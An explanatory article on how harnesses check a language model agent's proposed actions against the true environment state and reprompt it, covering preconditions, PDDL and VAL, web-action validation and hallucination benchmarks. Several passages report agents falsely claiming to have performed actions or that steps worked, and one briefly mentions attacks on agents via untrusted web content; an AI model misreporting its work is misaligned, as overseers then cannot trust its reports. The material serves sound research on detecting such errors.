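# Checking a language model agent's actions against its environment and reprompting it to correct errors

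## What an invalid action is and how the checking loop works

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text) chooses actions in an environment, such as a text game, a simulated house, a robot's workspace or a code repository. The model only writes text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into an action, runs it and returns the result. Some actions are invalid because they do not fit the environment, such as opening a file that does not exist or picking up a mug that is in another room. A program with access to the true state of the environment can catch many of these errors. It can then reprompt the model, which means sending it a message about the error and asking for another action.

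### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes what the harness does in this cycle. The harness takes the user's request and builds a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. It queries the model, runs whatever tool the response calls for, adds the result (the observation) to the prompt and queries again. The prompt grows with every step, and one request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model's context window limits the total input and output text per query. Failed actions and their error messages also take up space in that window unless the harness removes them.

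The model's input can also leave out part of the environment's state. In *RewardFlow*, a paper on training such agents, Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) treat the input as a combination of the task description, the current observation and the relevant history, and note that the current observation may not reveal the full state. A checker helps because it can look up what the prompt leaves out.

### State, precondition and effect in a kitchen

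*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a household text game that agent researchers still use. The player gets a task, such as putting a cool apple in the microwave, and types commands like "go to", "take", "open" and "heat". Behind the text, the game stores its state as a set of facts. If the player is standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside, the facts are at(player, microwave), in(mug, microwave), closed(microwave) and openable(microwave). Opening the microwave replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave) and leaves the other facts unchanged.

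This notation comes from classical planning. In the course slides *Planning representation and complexity*, an action consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions, the facts it deletes and the facts it adds. If all the preconditions hold in state *s*, the next state is *s* minus the deleted facts plus the added ones. Any fact missing from *s* counts as false, so a checker never has to handle unknown facts, though it would for a robot with one camera.

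In a transcript that Feng and colleagues print, an agent enters "go to cabinet 1", and the game replies that the player has arrived and that the cabinet is closed. The agent then enters the same command again, and the game replies "Nothing happens." If going somewhere has the precondition that the player is not already there, the precondition was true for the first command and false for the second. Whether an action is valid therefore depends on the state as well as the action, so no list of good and bad commands can capture it.

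"Nothing happens" is a poor error message because Shridhar and colleagues use it in ALFWorld both for actions that fail and for actions that change nothing. From this reply alone, a model cannot distinguish a misspelt object from a closed door or a redundant step, though a program that reads the stored facts can. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, put five families of text games into one benchmark and found that, unlike ALFWorld, the others have different messages for commands the game cannot parse and for impossible actions.

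### The formal definition

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, a study of coding agents, give a definition that carries over to other environments:

$$H(a, s) = \{\, p \in \phi(a) : \psi(p, s) = \text{false} \,\}$$

Here *s* is the state just before the action runs, which for a coding agent includes the file tree, the working directory and the available packages. The proposed action is *a*, and φ(*a*) is the set of facts *p* that *a* presupposes. The probe ψ takes a fact and a state and returns whether the fact holds in that state. *H*(*a*, *s*) is the set of presupposed facts that do not hold in *s*, and the action is invalid if this set is not empty.

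For the second "go to cabinet 1", φ(*a*) might contain "cabinet 1 exists" and "the player is not at cabinet 1". The probe returns true for the first condition and false for the second, so *H* contains only the second. One of the coding examples works the same way. An agent proposes a script with the line `from dvc import DVC`, which presupposes that a package called dvc exists and defines the name DVC. The package exists but doesn't define DVC, so *H* again contains only the second condition.

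Because *H* is a set of facts, its members can be used directly in a correction message. Robotics papers tend to use a coarser check. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) defines a function that returns 1 if running action *a* from state *s* respects the physical constraints and 0 if it does not. When the action is a whole movement, the function checks every intermediate state. This probably suits collisions better than a list of facts would, but a 0 alone does not show the model what to correct.

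The builder of the checker has to write φ, and *H* can never include a presupposition that is missing from φ. If φ omits "the player is not already there", the second "go to cabinet 1" becomes a legal but pointless action. The builder also has to decide what ψ returns when a probe is inconclusive. Shan and colleagues let the action pass in that case, which means fewer false alarms and more missed errors. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), which covers attacks on agents that read both images and text, is stricter and treats a precondition as unsupported if it is false, absent or drawn only from untrusted content. A payment recipient named only in an untrusted web page would fail that test even if the name were right.

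Whether an action is invalid doesn't depend on what the model could have known. If an agent guesses a file name because its prompt doesn't list the directory's contents, and the guess is wrong, the action is still invalid.

### Four errors that share a name

Papers use "hallucination" for at least four different errors, and a checker needs different things to catch each of them. Suppose the task is to put a cool apple in the microwave:

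| Error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed command | "apple to microwave please" | The command syntax |
| False precondition | Taking the apple from the fridge when the apple is on the table | The current state |
| False statement about the state | "The apple is now cool", when nothing has cooled it | The current state, and a way to get checkable claims out of prose |
| Valid action that does not serve the goal | Putting the apple in a drawer | The goal, and some estimate of what leads to it |

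Papers classify errors differently. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for household agents, counts both output in the wrong format and object names that the environment does not support as grammar errors. It counts an unmet precondition as a runtime error and scores goal satisfaction separately. Under the formula above, a nonexistent object is instead a false precondition.

The same wrong assumption can lead an agent to make a false statement and to attempt an invalid action, one whose preconditions are false. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) say that an output is a hallucination if it implies at least one claim that is false in a specified reference world. In their web example, an agent has to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent wrongly assumes that a submit button exists,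 so it tries to click one and writes that it will now click Submit. If an agent understands the page correctly but chooses a bad action, Liu and colleagues call this a planning error rather than a hallucination.

Papers define agent hallucinations differently, so two papers can report rates under the same name without counting any of the same errors. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) defines them as actions unfaithful to the instructions, the interaction history or the current observations. This includes pursuing an irrelevant goal or repeating a finished step. Soh and Lim use "action hallucination" only for physical violations, and "plan hallucination" for a plan that contains such a violation or misses the goal. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that also labels false statements, uses "action hallucination" for an agent's claim to have performed an action that isn't in the log.

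### Defining a hallucinated action by progress

Work on security planning leaves preconditions out of the definition. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, study a model that suggests steps for recovering a computer network after an attack. They call a step hallucinated if it leaves the expected time to recovery unchanged. Taken literally, this definition does not count a step that makes recovery slower as hallucinated. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, fix this by calling an action hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining, assuming all later actions are optimal.

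Both definitions count the first example, patching a vulnerability that does not exist, as a hallucination, because the patch presupposes the vulnerability and achieves nothing. They differ on the second example, shutting down a component unrelated to the attack. The component exists and the command works, so *H* is empty, but the network now takes longer to recover.

The progress definition is closer to what a user cares about, but it is much harder to test. Computing the expected recovery time would require knowing the attacker's behaviour, so the 2025 method has the language model estimate it. In the 2026 version, the model proposes several actions and predicts the time remaining after each. If the predictions differ too much, the system takes none of the actions, gathers feedback (for instance by trying an action in a virtual replica of the network) and asks for new candidates. Because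 this tests whether the predictions agree, several candidates with the same wrong prediction get a perfect consistency score. However, Hammar and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold keeps the chance of passing a hallucinated action below a chosen level, provided that new cases resemble the known hallucinations used to set the threshold.

In a small game, a program can measure progress after the attempts are over. Feng and colleagues join recorded attempts at the same task into a graph and count the steps from each state to the nearest observed success. This method requires at least one successful attempt. A precondition check needs only the current state and is exact for the facts it can probe, so it is the natural test to run before every action.

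### One pass through the loop

With a checker in place, one step of the agent looks like this, where *k* is the number of retries allowed:

```
repeat up to k + 1 times:
    a = parse(model(prompt))
    if a is malformed:
        H = {the syntax error}
    else:
        H = {p in phi(a) : psi(p, s) is false}
    if H is empty:
        run a and leave the loop
    prompt = prompt + correction_message(a, H)
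no valid action found: skip the step, end the task or ask a person
```

In the kitchen, the model proposes "go to cabinet 1" for the second time. The checker finds that the player is already there. The harness adds a correction message, something like "You are already at cabinet 1. It is closed." The model replaces its action with "open cabinet 1", which passes the same check and runs. If it had failed, the loop would have continued until the retries ran out. The builder has to decide in advance what happens then.

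Another way to check an action is to run it in the environment and see whether it fails. ALFWorld works this way, and failure does little harm there because a failed command changes nothing. But a shell command may do part of its work before it fails, so the retry starts from a different state, and a robot may already have hit something. Read-only probes before execution avoid both problems.

Without the line that extends the prompt, the loop resamples instead of reprompting, which means it draws another answer without telling the model what was wrong. BUTLER, the agent in Shridhar and colleagues' paper, used an early version of this. The message "Nothing happens" gives no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its top-ranked command tends to repeat the same failure. After a failed action, BUTLER generated alternative commands, kept the five best and tried them in order until one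 worked. Shridhar and colleagues found that this helped in most cases but was not guaranteed to succeed.

Resampling is less likely to produce a valid action when the model errs often on that prompt. If each draw is invalid with probability *h*, independently of the others, then all *N* draws are invalid with probability *h*^*N*. Three draws all fail about 3% of the time at *h* = 0.3 and 73% of the time at *h* = 0.9. Reprompting is meant to help when *h* is high by changing the prompt, and so changing *h*. A fair test of a correction message compares it with resampling at the same number of model calls, because a comparison with no retry would attribute to the message errors that a second draw would have fixed anyway.

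### The measures

A checker can be measured by its precision, the share of flagged actions that really are invalid, and its recall, the share of invalid actions that it flags. On a benchmark of 2,508 actions, 1,401 of them invalid, Shan and colleagues' checker flagged 1,011 invalid actions and 64 valid ones. Its precision was therefore 1,011 / 1,075, or 0.94, and its recall was 1,011 / 1,401, or 0.72. The two numbers should be read together, because a checker that flagged every action would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.56. Low precision is the more troublesome fault in a retry loop, because each false alarm steers the model away from an action that would have worked.

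The repair rate is the share of flagged actions whose first replacement no longer has the flagged fault. The replacement may have a new fault, and the rate excludes invalid actions that the checker missed, so many invalid actions can get through even when the repair rate is high.

Executability is the share of plans, or of single steps, that the environment can carry out. It matters which of the two a paper reports, because if 95% of steps are executable and failures are independent, only about 60% of ten-step plans run from start to finish.

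Task success is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal. Some benchmarks also give partial credit. In the kinds of rooms it had seen in training, BUTLER completed 19% of tasks in the simulated house but met 31% of the separate goal conditions. The effect of an invalid step also varies. In ALFWorld, an invalid command wastes a turn and the task can still succeed, whereas under Soh and Lim's definition a single physical violation fails the whole plan. Task success can also stay flat while every other measure improves. In the kitchen transcript, for example, the replacement command "open cabinet 1" was valid, but the cabinet was empty.

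## Building a checker that tests actions against the true state

Checking a proposed action or plan takes up to seven steps:

1. Parse the text to find the proposed action.
2. Map it to one of the actions the environment offers.
3. Bind the action's parameters to particular objects.
4. Look up the action's preconditions.
5. Test each precondition against the current state.
6. If the model proposed a whole plan, apply the action's effects and move on to the next action.
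7. Report the first action that fails, with all of its false preconditions.

Steps 4 and 5 are φ and ψ from the formula above. A checker can go wrong before it reaches either of them.

### From text to a bound action

Parsing is easy when the model sticks to a fixed format, but models sometimes break it. Some of these errors are safe to fix without a retry. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-browsing agent whose harness changes `false` to `False` where the command syntax requires it. If the model writes several actions instead of one, the harness keeps the first. This is a bit riskier, because the model may have gone on to reject that action.

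Mapping a model's text to commands can fail less visibly. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 planned for a simulated household robot with 22 actions. GPT-4 didn't always follow the prescribed format, so a second GPT-4 call translated its free text into commands. The first of the four worked examples in the translation prompt is wrong. In it, a bowl should go on dining_table_1, but the command puts it on side_table_1.

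After a mistake like this, the checker tests an action that the model never proposed. If the side table exists and is free, the check passes and the bowl ends up on the wrong table. If the check fails, the model gets an error message about a table it didn't mention. A simple safeguard, which would have caught this error, is to require that every object name in the command also appear in the original text.

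Binding fails when the text doesn't pick out one object. "Put mashed apple_1 in/on plate_1" doesn't say where the plate is, which the household command requires. Guan and colleagues' translator should then report that information is missing, and the harness prompts for a new plan. If the room has two plates, "the plate" is ambiguous, and a guess may lead to a correct verdict about the wrong plate. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a checker for agents that call software interfaces, and its checks before an action runs therefore include whether each reference is unambiguous.

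### A worked example in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a standard toy problem in planning. A robot hand moves blocks around a table one at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose A is on B, B and C are on the table and the hand is empty. The state is then:

on(A, B), on-table(B), on-table(C), clear(A), clear(C), hand-empty

The model proposes to pick up B. The checker maps this to the action pick-up, binds its parameter to B and finds three preconditions:

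| Precondition | In the current state |
|---|---|
| on-table(B) | True |
| hand-empty | True |
| clear(B) | False |

The fact clear(B) is not in the state, and a missing fact counts as false. *H* therefore contains only clear(B), and the checker rejects the action.

Suppose the model now proposes a plan that moves A out of the way first: unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B. The checker tests each action against the state that the previous one produces.

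| Action | Preconditions | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstack(A, B) | on(A, B), clear(A), hand-empty | on(A, B), clear(A), hand-empty | holding(A), clear(B) |
| put-down(A) | holding(A) | holding(A) | on-table(A), clear(A), hand-empty |

After these two steps, all three blocks are clear and on the table, and the hand is empty. The three preconditions of pick-up(B) now hold, so the checker accepts the plan. If it had tested every action against the original state, it would have rejected put-down(A), because the hand was empty at the start.

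Once the hand has lifted A, clear(B) is true but hand-empty is false. A model that unstacked A and then immediately tried to lift B would correct the reported error but fail the hand-empty precondition.

The checker stops at the first failing action because later failures may only be consequences of it. In the plan "pick up B, stack B on C", if the first action fails, the second fails too because the hand isn't holding B. Reporting both failures would make one problem look like two. But if the first failing action has several false preconditions, the checker should list them all, since the model may have to fix each one.

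The checker depends on correct rules. When Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the household rules, its rule for picking up an object didn't account for anything stacked on top. In Blocksworld, the same omission would remove clear(B) from the preconditions, and the checker would accept the original proposal. GPT-4's rule for slicing was too strict. It required the food to be both on a cutting board and directly on a piece of furniture, so a checker using it would reject every attempt to slice food.

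Effects can also be wrong. GPT-4's rule for mashing food in a blender both deleted and added the fact that the food was in the receptacle. Planning programs conventionally apply deletions before additions, so the fact ends up true and the contradiction passes without an error.

To find such errors, Guan and colleagues suggest taking a plan that a person believes will work and running it through the rules. The first rejected step points to an incorrect precondition or a wrong effect of an earlier action. This won't reveal missing preconditions. To find those, the builder has to look at actions that the checker accepted but the environment refused.

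### PDDL and the validator VAL

The usual language for writing such rules is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A domain file defines the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL, the pick-up action looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x - block)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
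  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The variable `?x` stands for any block, and binding replaces it with B. A builder who doesn't need a planner can write the rules in an ordinary programming language instead. In *CASSANDRA* (2026), a language model writes the rules, and each precondition is a small Python function that takes the state and action and returns text feedback.

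VAL is a program that checks a plan against a PDDL domain and problem. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, explain that they first built it for a planning competition, where it validated several thousand plans. A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and valid if the goal also holds at the end. Guan and colleagues, who sent VAL's output back to GPT-4, distinguish three kinds of report. If the goal in the example is to have B on C, they would arise as follows:

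| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Unmet precondition | The plan picks up B while A is on it |
| Unmet goal | The plan stops after putting A down |
| Illegal parameter | The plan picks up D, and there is no block D |

Checking one action at a time can produce the reports about preconditions and parameters, but an unmet goal is a fault only if it is still unmet when the plan ends. The documentation of *VAL.js*, a program for calling VAL from JavaScript, gives sample output for an unmet goal: "Goal not achieved" followed by "Set p to true". This output includes the fact that has to change but no action that would change it.

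Even when a checker's verdict is correct, its report can be confusing. In one of Guan and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 had to put a fork, a spoon and a knife on the dining table. VAL rejected step 10, in which the robot takes the spoon out of a lunch box in the fridge. The report listed three unmet conditions: the fridge has a flat surface to work on, the lunch box cannot be opened, and the lunch box is open. The last two were presumably alternatives in the rule (either the box has no lid or the lid is open), but the report joined them with "and", so read literally, the lunch box had to be both impossible to open and open.

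VAL also handles quantities that change while an action is running, such as a battery's charge. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition that must hold throughout an action lasting from *t* = 0 to *t* = 3:

$$t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0$$

The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so a checker that tested only the endpoints would accept the action. But the condition fails at *t* = 1, where the left side is −1. To catch this, VAL has to find where the expression crosses zero. The same problem arises for any action with a duration, such as moving a robot arm past an obstacle.

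Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL itself accepted some flawed plans and crashed on some correct ones. A sound checker never accepts an invalid action or plan, so the version they tested was not sound. They wrote a replacement that handles a subset of PDDL, with a computer-checked proof that the program follows their definition of a valid plan. Its speed was competitive with VAL's.

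The proof doesn't cover the rules the user supplies, and for most people building an agent, wrong rules are probably a bigger worry than bugs in VAL. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting* page recommends VAL's parser for checking that a file follows the PDDL standard, but only 3 of the 59 errors in GPT-4's rules were syntax errors. The rest were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects.

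### Where the true state comes from

A checker needs to know which facts hold now, as well as which facts the action requires. There are four common sources:

| Source | What it costs | How it can be wrong or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator's stored state | Building the simulator and getting access to its internals | It can differ from the real environment |
| A hand-written rule model that updates its own state | Writing preconditions and effects for every action | Rules can be wrong, and unexpected events go unrecorded |
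| Live read-only queries | Time for each query, and permission to make it | The answer can expire before the action runs |
| The environment's error message | Trying the action | The message can be vague or missing, and the failed action may have changed something |

Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) combined these sources in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*. They wrote PDDL rules by hand and, in simulated houses, read the state from the simulator. On a four-legged robot with an arm, they took the state from a three-dimensional map that object-detection software built from camera images. They still entered some facts by hand, such as whether an object can be picked up, because they wanted to test the planning without too many perception errors. They argue that a partial set of rules is enough to start with, since the language model can handle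 whatever the rules don't cover. The checker can't catch errors in those cases, though.

A rule model can also track the state by applying the effects of each accepted action. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) does this for events in stories, and rejects impossible events before they can introduce errors into the record of later states. This suits stories because nothing happens outside the text. But if a robot accidentally drops an apple, the rule model still lists the apple as held, and later checks use the wrong state. Reading the state again after every action prevents this, if the environment allows it.

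Live queries avoid such drift. Shan and colleagues' probes inspect a coding agent's actual workspace, and *ACCORD*'s checker can make several read-only queries about one proposed action. However, the environment can still change between the query and the action. For example, another process may delete a file just after the checker confirms that it exists. Querying immediately before execution leaves less time for such changes, but the harness still has to handle an error from the environment.

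The agent in *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) cannot observe the true state, so it learns of a failure only from what the environment returns, such as an error message or a failed test. How useful this feedback is depends on how the messages are written. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) is a benchmark based on Minecraft's crafting screen. If an agent tries to move an item from a slot to the same slot, it gets a reply that the two slots must differ. A model can act on that much more easily than on ALFWorld's "Nothing happens".

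### When to check

Checking a whole plan in advance catches errors before the agent acts and lets the checker test whether the plan reaches the goal. But it requires a complete initial state and correct effects for every action. Guan and colleagues assume full knowledge of the state and perfect readings of it. *Plancraft* comes close to this ideal case, because only one agent acts, actions have predictable effects and the inventory is fully visible. An agent searching a house for an apple, however, can't know in advance which cabinet to take it from.

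A plan that fails partway also leaves the effects of its earlier steps in place. In the simulated kitchens of *Ego2World* (2026), a rejected step changes nothing, but the simulator doesn't undo the accepted steps before it. If step 6 fails, the checker has to test the replacement plan from the state after step 5.

Checking each action just before it runs requires only the current state and the action's preconditions. Byrd and colleagues take the unusual approach of giving those preconditions to a conventional planning program as a goal. If the program returns an empty plan, the preconditions already hold and the action runs. Otherwise, the program looks for steps that would make them true. For pick-up(B), it would find the two-step repair above, and the system would carry out those steps before picking up B, without asking the language model again.

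They tested this on 134 ALFWorld tasks. GPT-4o mini's proposals were invalid 26% of the time and GPT-4o's 23% of the time. The planning program repaired 53% of GPT-4o mini's invalid proposals and 70% of GPT-4o's. Task success rose from 35% to 81% with GPT-4o mini and from 62% to 97% with GPT-4o, and the average gain across all the language models tested was 40 percentage points. These large gains come from checking combined with automatic repair, so they don't show how much a correction message would have achieved. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer invalid proposals.

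The robot results are less clear. The robot completed seven of ten tasks with the check and five without it. The check led to success on five tasks that had failed without it, but the robot also failed three that it had completed without it. With so few tasks and only one result reported for each, this is weak evidence that the check helped on the real robot.

Waiting for an action to fail needs no rules and suits environments like ALFWorld, where failure is harmless. *ACCORD* checks actions that change the environment but lets reads run unchecked. This seems like a good default, because a failed read usually does no damage and its error message is often as informative as a check.

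### Checking web actions before they run

Actions on websites are hard to check because the agent sees only the current page, while much of the state is stored on a server. WebOperator checks what it can in two ways.

For most actions, the checker reads the page's accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers and similar tools. It rejects clicks on buttons that are disabled or don't exist, and attempts to type into read-only fields. These tests are quick and leave the page unchanged.

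The tree can't show whether a web address works, so WebOperator opens the address in a spare tab, inspects the page and closes the tab. The spare tab shares the agent's login, so it loads the page the agent would get. The shared login also means the test isn't strictly read-only. If opening an address logged the user out, testing it would log the agent out.

If an action fails either test, the model gets feedback and can try again, up to five times per step. Dihan and colleagues measured the effect on 155 web tasks with GPT-4o. Adding validation to an agent that proposes one action at a time raised its success rate from 49.0% (76 tasks) to 53.5% (83 tasks). The average number of generated actions fell from 9.17 to 8.67.

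A gain of seven tasks is modest, and another run might give a different figure. Some of the gain may also come from the extra attempts, since the comparison doesn't include a condition where the model samples again without feedback. A small effect is plausible because the check only covers faults visible on the page or at the address. For example, it can miss that the last item has just sold out if the "Buy" button is still enabled.

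### When the checker cannot decide

A robot's camera can miss facts that are true, so the checker can no longer safely treat missing facts as false. If the top of block B is out of view, clear(B) is missing, and the checker blocks an action that may be fine. The checker can also accept an action without evidence. For example, if an action requires that the microwave is not running but the display is out of view, the checker treats "running" as false and accepts the action.

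A probe should therefore be able to return "unknown" as well as true and false. The checker rejects an action if any precondition is false. If none is false but some are unknown, it can try another probe. If that doesn't help, it should usually let the action pass. The checker is then no longer sound, because some of the actions it passes this way will be invalid.

The checker passes them because a false alarm is usually the worse mistake in a retry loop. If the checker wrongly blocks an action, the action never runs and nothing reveals the error, whereas the environment will often reject a wrongly passed action anyway, which uses up one step.

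The choice can be put in numbers. Let *q* be the probability that the undecided action is valid, *B* the cost of wrongly blocking it and *P* the cost of wrongly passing it. Passing has the lower expected cost when

$$(1 - q)\,P < q\,B$$

In Byrd and colleagues' ALFWorld test, roughly three quarters of all GPT-4o's proposed actions were valid. If the same share of undecided actions is valid, passing them is better than blocking them unless a wrong pass does more than three times as much harm as a wrong block. Undecided actions may be invalid more often than average, which would lower the threshold below three times.

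For a payment or a deletion, *P* can be hundreds of times larger than *B*, so the checker should stop and ask a person. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that makes this choice with an adjustable threshold. Before each action that changes something, a model that reads text and images estimates the probability that the action should not run, and the system blocks the action if the estimate reaches the threshold. If the estimates are accurate, the inequality above puts the best threshold at *B*/(*B* + *P*). That is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.1 when a wrong pass is nine times as bad as a wrong block, so a harness could reasonably use a lower threshold for deleting a file than for creating one.

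## Checking what the agent says about its environment

An agent can make a false statement and still propose an action the environment allows. For example, it might wrongly say that a drawer holds a key, that it has saved a file or that its last step worked. A precondition check accepts the action because it doesn't test the statement, which stays in the prompt and can mislead the model at later steps.

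### From a sentence to a test

To test a statement, a program extracts the claim, turns it into a question with one answer in the recorded state or the action log, and compares the agent's answer with the recorded one. Suppose an agent writes, "I've put the key in drawer 2." The state shows whether the key is in drawer 2 now, and the log shows whether the agent successfully put it there. The program needs both records because somebody else may have put the key in the drawer, or moved it after the agent put it there.

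Extracting claims is usually the hard part, since they aren't marked in prose. A harness can avoid most of the problem by prompting the agent to state its claims in a fixed format. In the robot system described in *Gamma* (2026), every claim is that an event happened, that a plan step is complete or that an object is at certain coordinates. A verifier compares each claim with recent camera evidence and can admit, correct, reject or defer it. In one example, the agent claimed to have pressed a button that disappears when pressed. The button was still visible in every frame, so the verifier deferred the claim and the robot tried again.

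Some statements have no answer that a program could look up:

| Statement | What settles it |
|---|---|
| "Drawer 2 holds a key" | The current state |
| "I saved the file" | The action log, and the file before and after |
| "The last step worked" | The facts that the step should have changed |
| "The flood will reach the door in three steps" | A simulation that follows the environment's rules |
| "The door opened because I had the key" | The rules, or a replay without the key |
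| "The task is done" | A written test for the goal |
| "The key is probably in the drawer" | Nothing, for a single statement |
| "This is the neatest solution" | Nothing |

### What the agent has seen and what it hasn't

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, built a benchmark around their definition of hallucination as a claim that is false in a reference world. Models answer questions about three environments:

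| Environment | Size | Questions | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld (rooms on a square grid) | 33 levels | 839 | The simulator's state |
| Chess | 7 levels | 350 | A chess engine |
| Linux terminal | 110 software tasks | 529 | GPT-5.4, working from recorded commands, outputs and file changes |

The benchmark separates the true state of the environment from what the model could observe. In one gridworld level, the agent never sees inside four sealed rooms. The simulator stores their contents, but a model should answer "can't determine" when its observations don't settle a question. A checker that compares claims only with the true state would accept a lucky guess about what the rooms contain. To catch unsupported guesses, the checker also needs a record of what the harness has shown the model.

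Sources can also disagree, so the benchmark needs a rule for which one takes precedence. In the gridworld, the agent's own observations override signs and notice boards, some of which are wrong.

These are the overall error rates for some of the models:

| Model | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
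| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.1% | 62.9% | 51.8% |

The gap between the thinking models and the rest is partly due to different output limits. In the terminal test, thinking models could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) and the others only 256.

Error rates varied widely between kinds of question. In the gridworld, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about directly visible facts and 25.3% of questions about causes and future states. It almost always said "can't determine" when it should have. In the terminal, by contrast, it was wrong on 23.1% of the questions that tested whether it recognised the limits of its evidence, and on less than 3% of every other kind. A terminal history in this test runs to tens of thousands of characters, which probably makes it harder to tell that something is missing. For a coding agent,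 claims that the log neither supports nor contradicts therefore deserve particular attention.

Written descriptions sometimes raised error rates. On one level, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking rose from 28.4% to 42.0% when a notice board stated the rules correctly. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models trust text too much, but o3's error rate on the same level fell from 18.8% to 13.7%. A wrong description also hurt the models that were best at chess. When Liu and colleagues added a line of notation with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, even though the prompt still contained the correct board.

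The benchmark measures how well models answer questions, not how often they make false statements unprompted while working. GPT-4o mini produced all the sessions in the terminal test, so the models tested were answering questions about another model's work. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions and answers and also rated how answerable the questions were, so some of the recorded errors may be due to faulty labels.

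In a separate gridworld experiment that was closer to normal agent use, models answered the questions during a conversation about navigation. GPT-5.5's error rate was 27.4% with the navigation history and 40.7% on the same states without it. Five of the twelve models did significantly better with the history and none did significantly worse, so acting in an environment may help a model keep track of it.

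### Inventing objects that the task needs

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested what models do when a household task doesn't fit the scene. The model receives a task and a list of objects with their possible states. It has to write the goal as a set of facts, such as that the soap is inside the washing machine. Chakraborty and colleagues removed an object that the task needs, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. They then asked of each missing object whether the model's output mentioned it. In the VirtualHome simulator, the answer was yes this often:

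| Model | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 47.6% | 70.7% |

These are old models, and the rates depend heavily on the environment. In a second simulator, BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o's rates were 10.7% and 9.9%. BEHAVIOR's task descriptions are closer to the required output, so the model has less to fill in.

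Invented states were rarer. One model gave a chair the state "arranged", which wasn't one of the chair's permitted states. In unrelated scenes, only 1.4% of the states GPT-4o mentioned were invented, compared with 1.2% with unmodified prompts. The small difference is unsurprising, because the prompt changes concerned objects.

Counting mentions of objects the scene doesn't name is a crude way to check claims. In another condition, the task warned against bumping into a printer, though the scene had none. A model that wrote "not touching the printer" as a goal counted as hallucinating, but the goal is harmless and already satisfied. When the scene called a bucket a "pail", writing "bucket" also counted as hallucinating. The mismatch is a real fault if the next program needs exact names, but a claim checker that can't match synonyms will flag true statements.

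Chakraborty and colleagues also tried correcting three small models. One message said only that the response was inconsistent with the scene, and the other named the objects that weren't there. In unrelated scenes, the rate of mentioning missing objects changed as follows:

| Model | No correction | General message | Objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.8% | 60.6% | 34.7% |
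| Qwen 14B | 70.7% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

Naming the objects works clearly better on this measure, but it may not reduce invention overall. After the general message, 18.9% of all the objects Qwen mentioned weren't in the scene, compared with 20.8% after the specific one. The model may have replaced the named objects with other invented ones, or it may have mentioned fewer real objects. The experiment also has no resampling condition for comparison.

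### Noticing that the last action changed nothing

*MIRAGE-Bench* tests whether agents stay faithful to their instructions, history and observations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran agents in six existing environments and saved the full input at steps where the prompt contained enough evidence for a correct decision. Every model gets the same saved inputs and writes one next step for each, which a judge model scores (a later section covers how reliable such judges are).

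For one group of snapshots, they replaced the observation after an action with the one before it, so that the action appeared to have had no effect. In an example from a workplace chat program, the agent has to tell Mike and Mark about their invalid passwords. It tries to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, but the page still shows Mike's. The agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mike the message meant for Mark.

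| Model | Hallucinated after an action with no effect | Hallucinated across all snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 43.3% |

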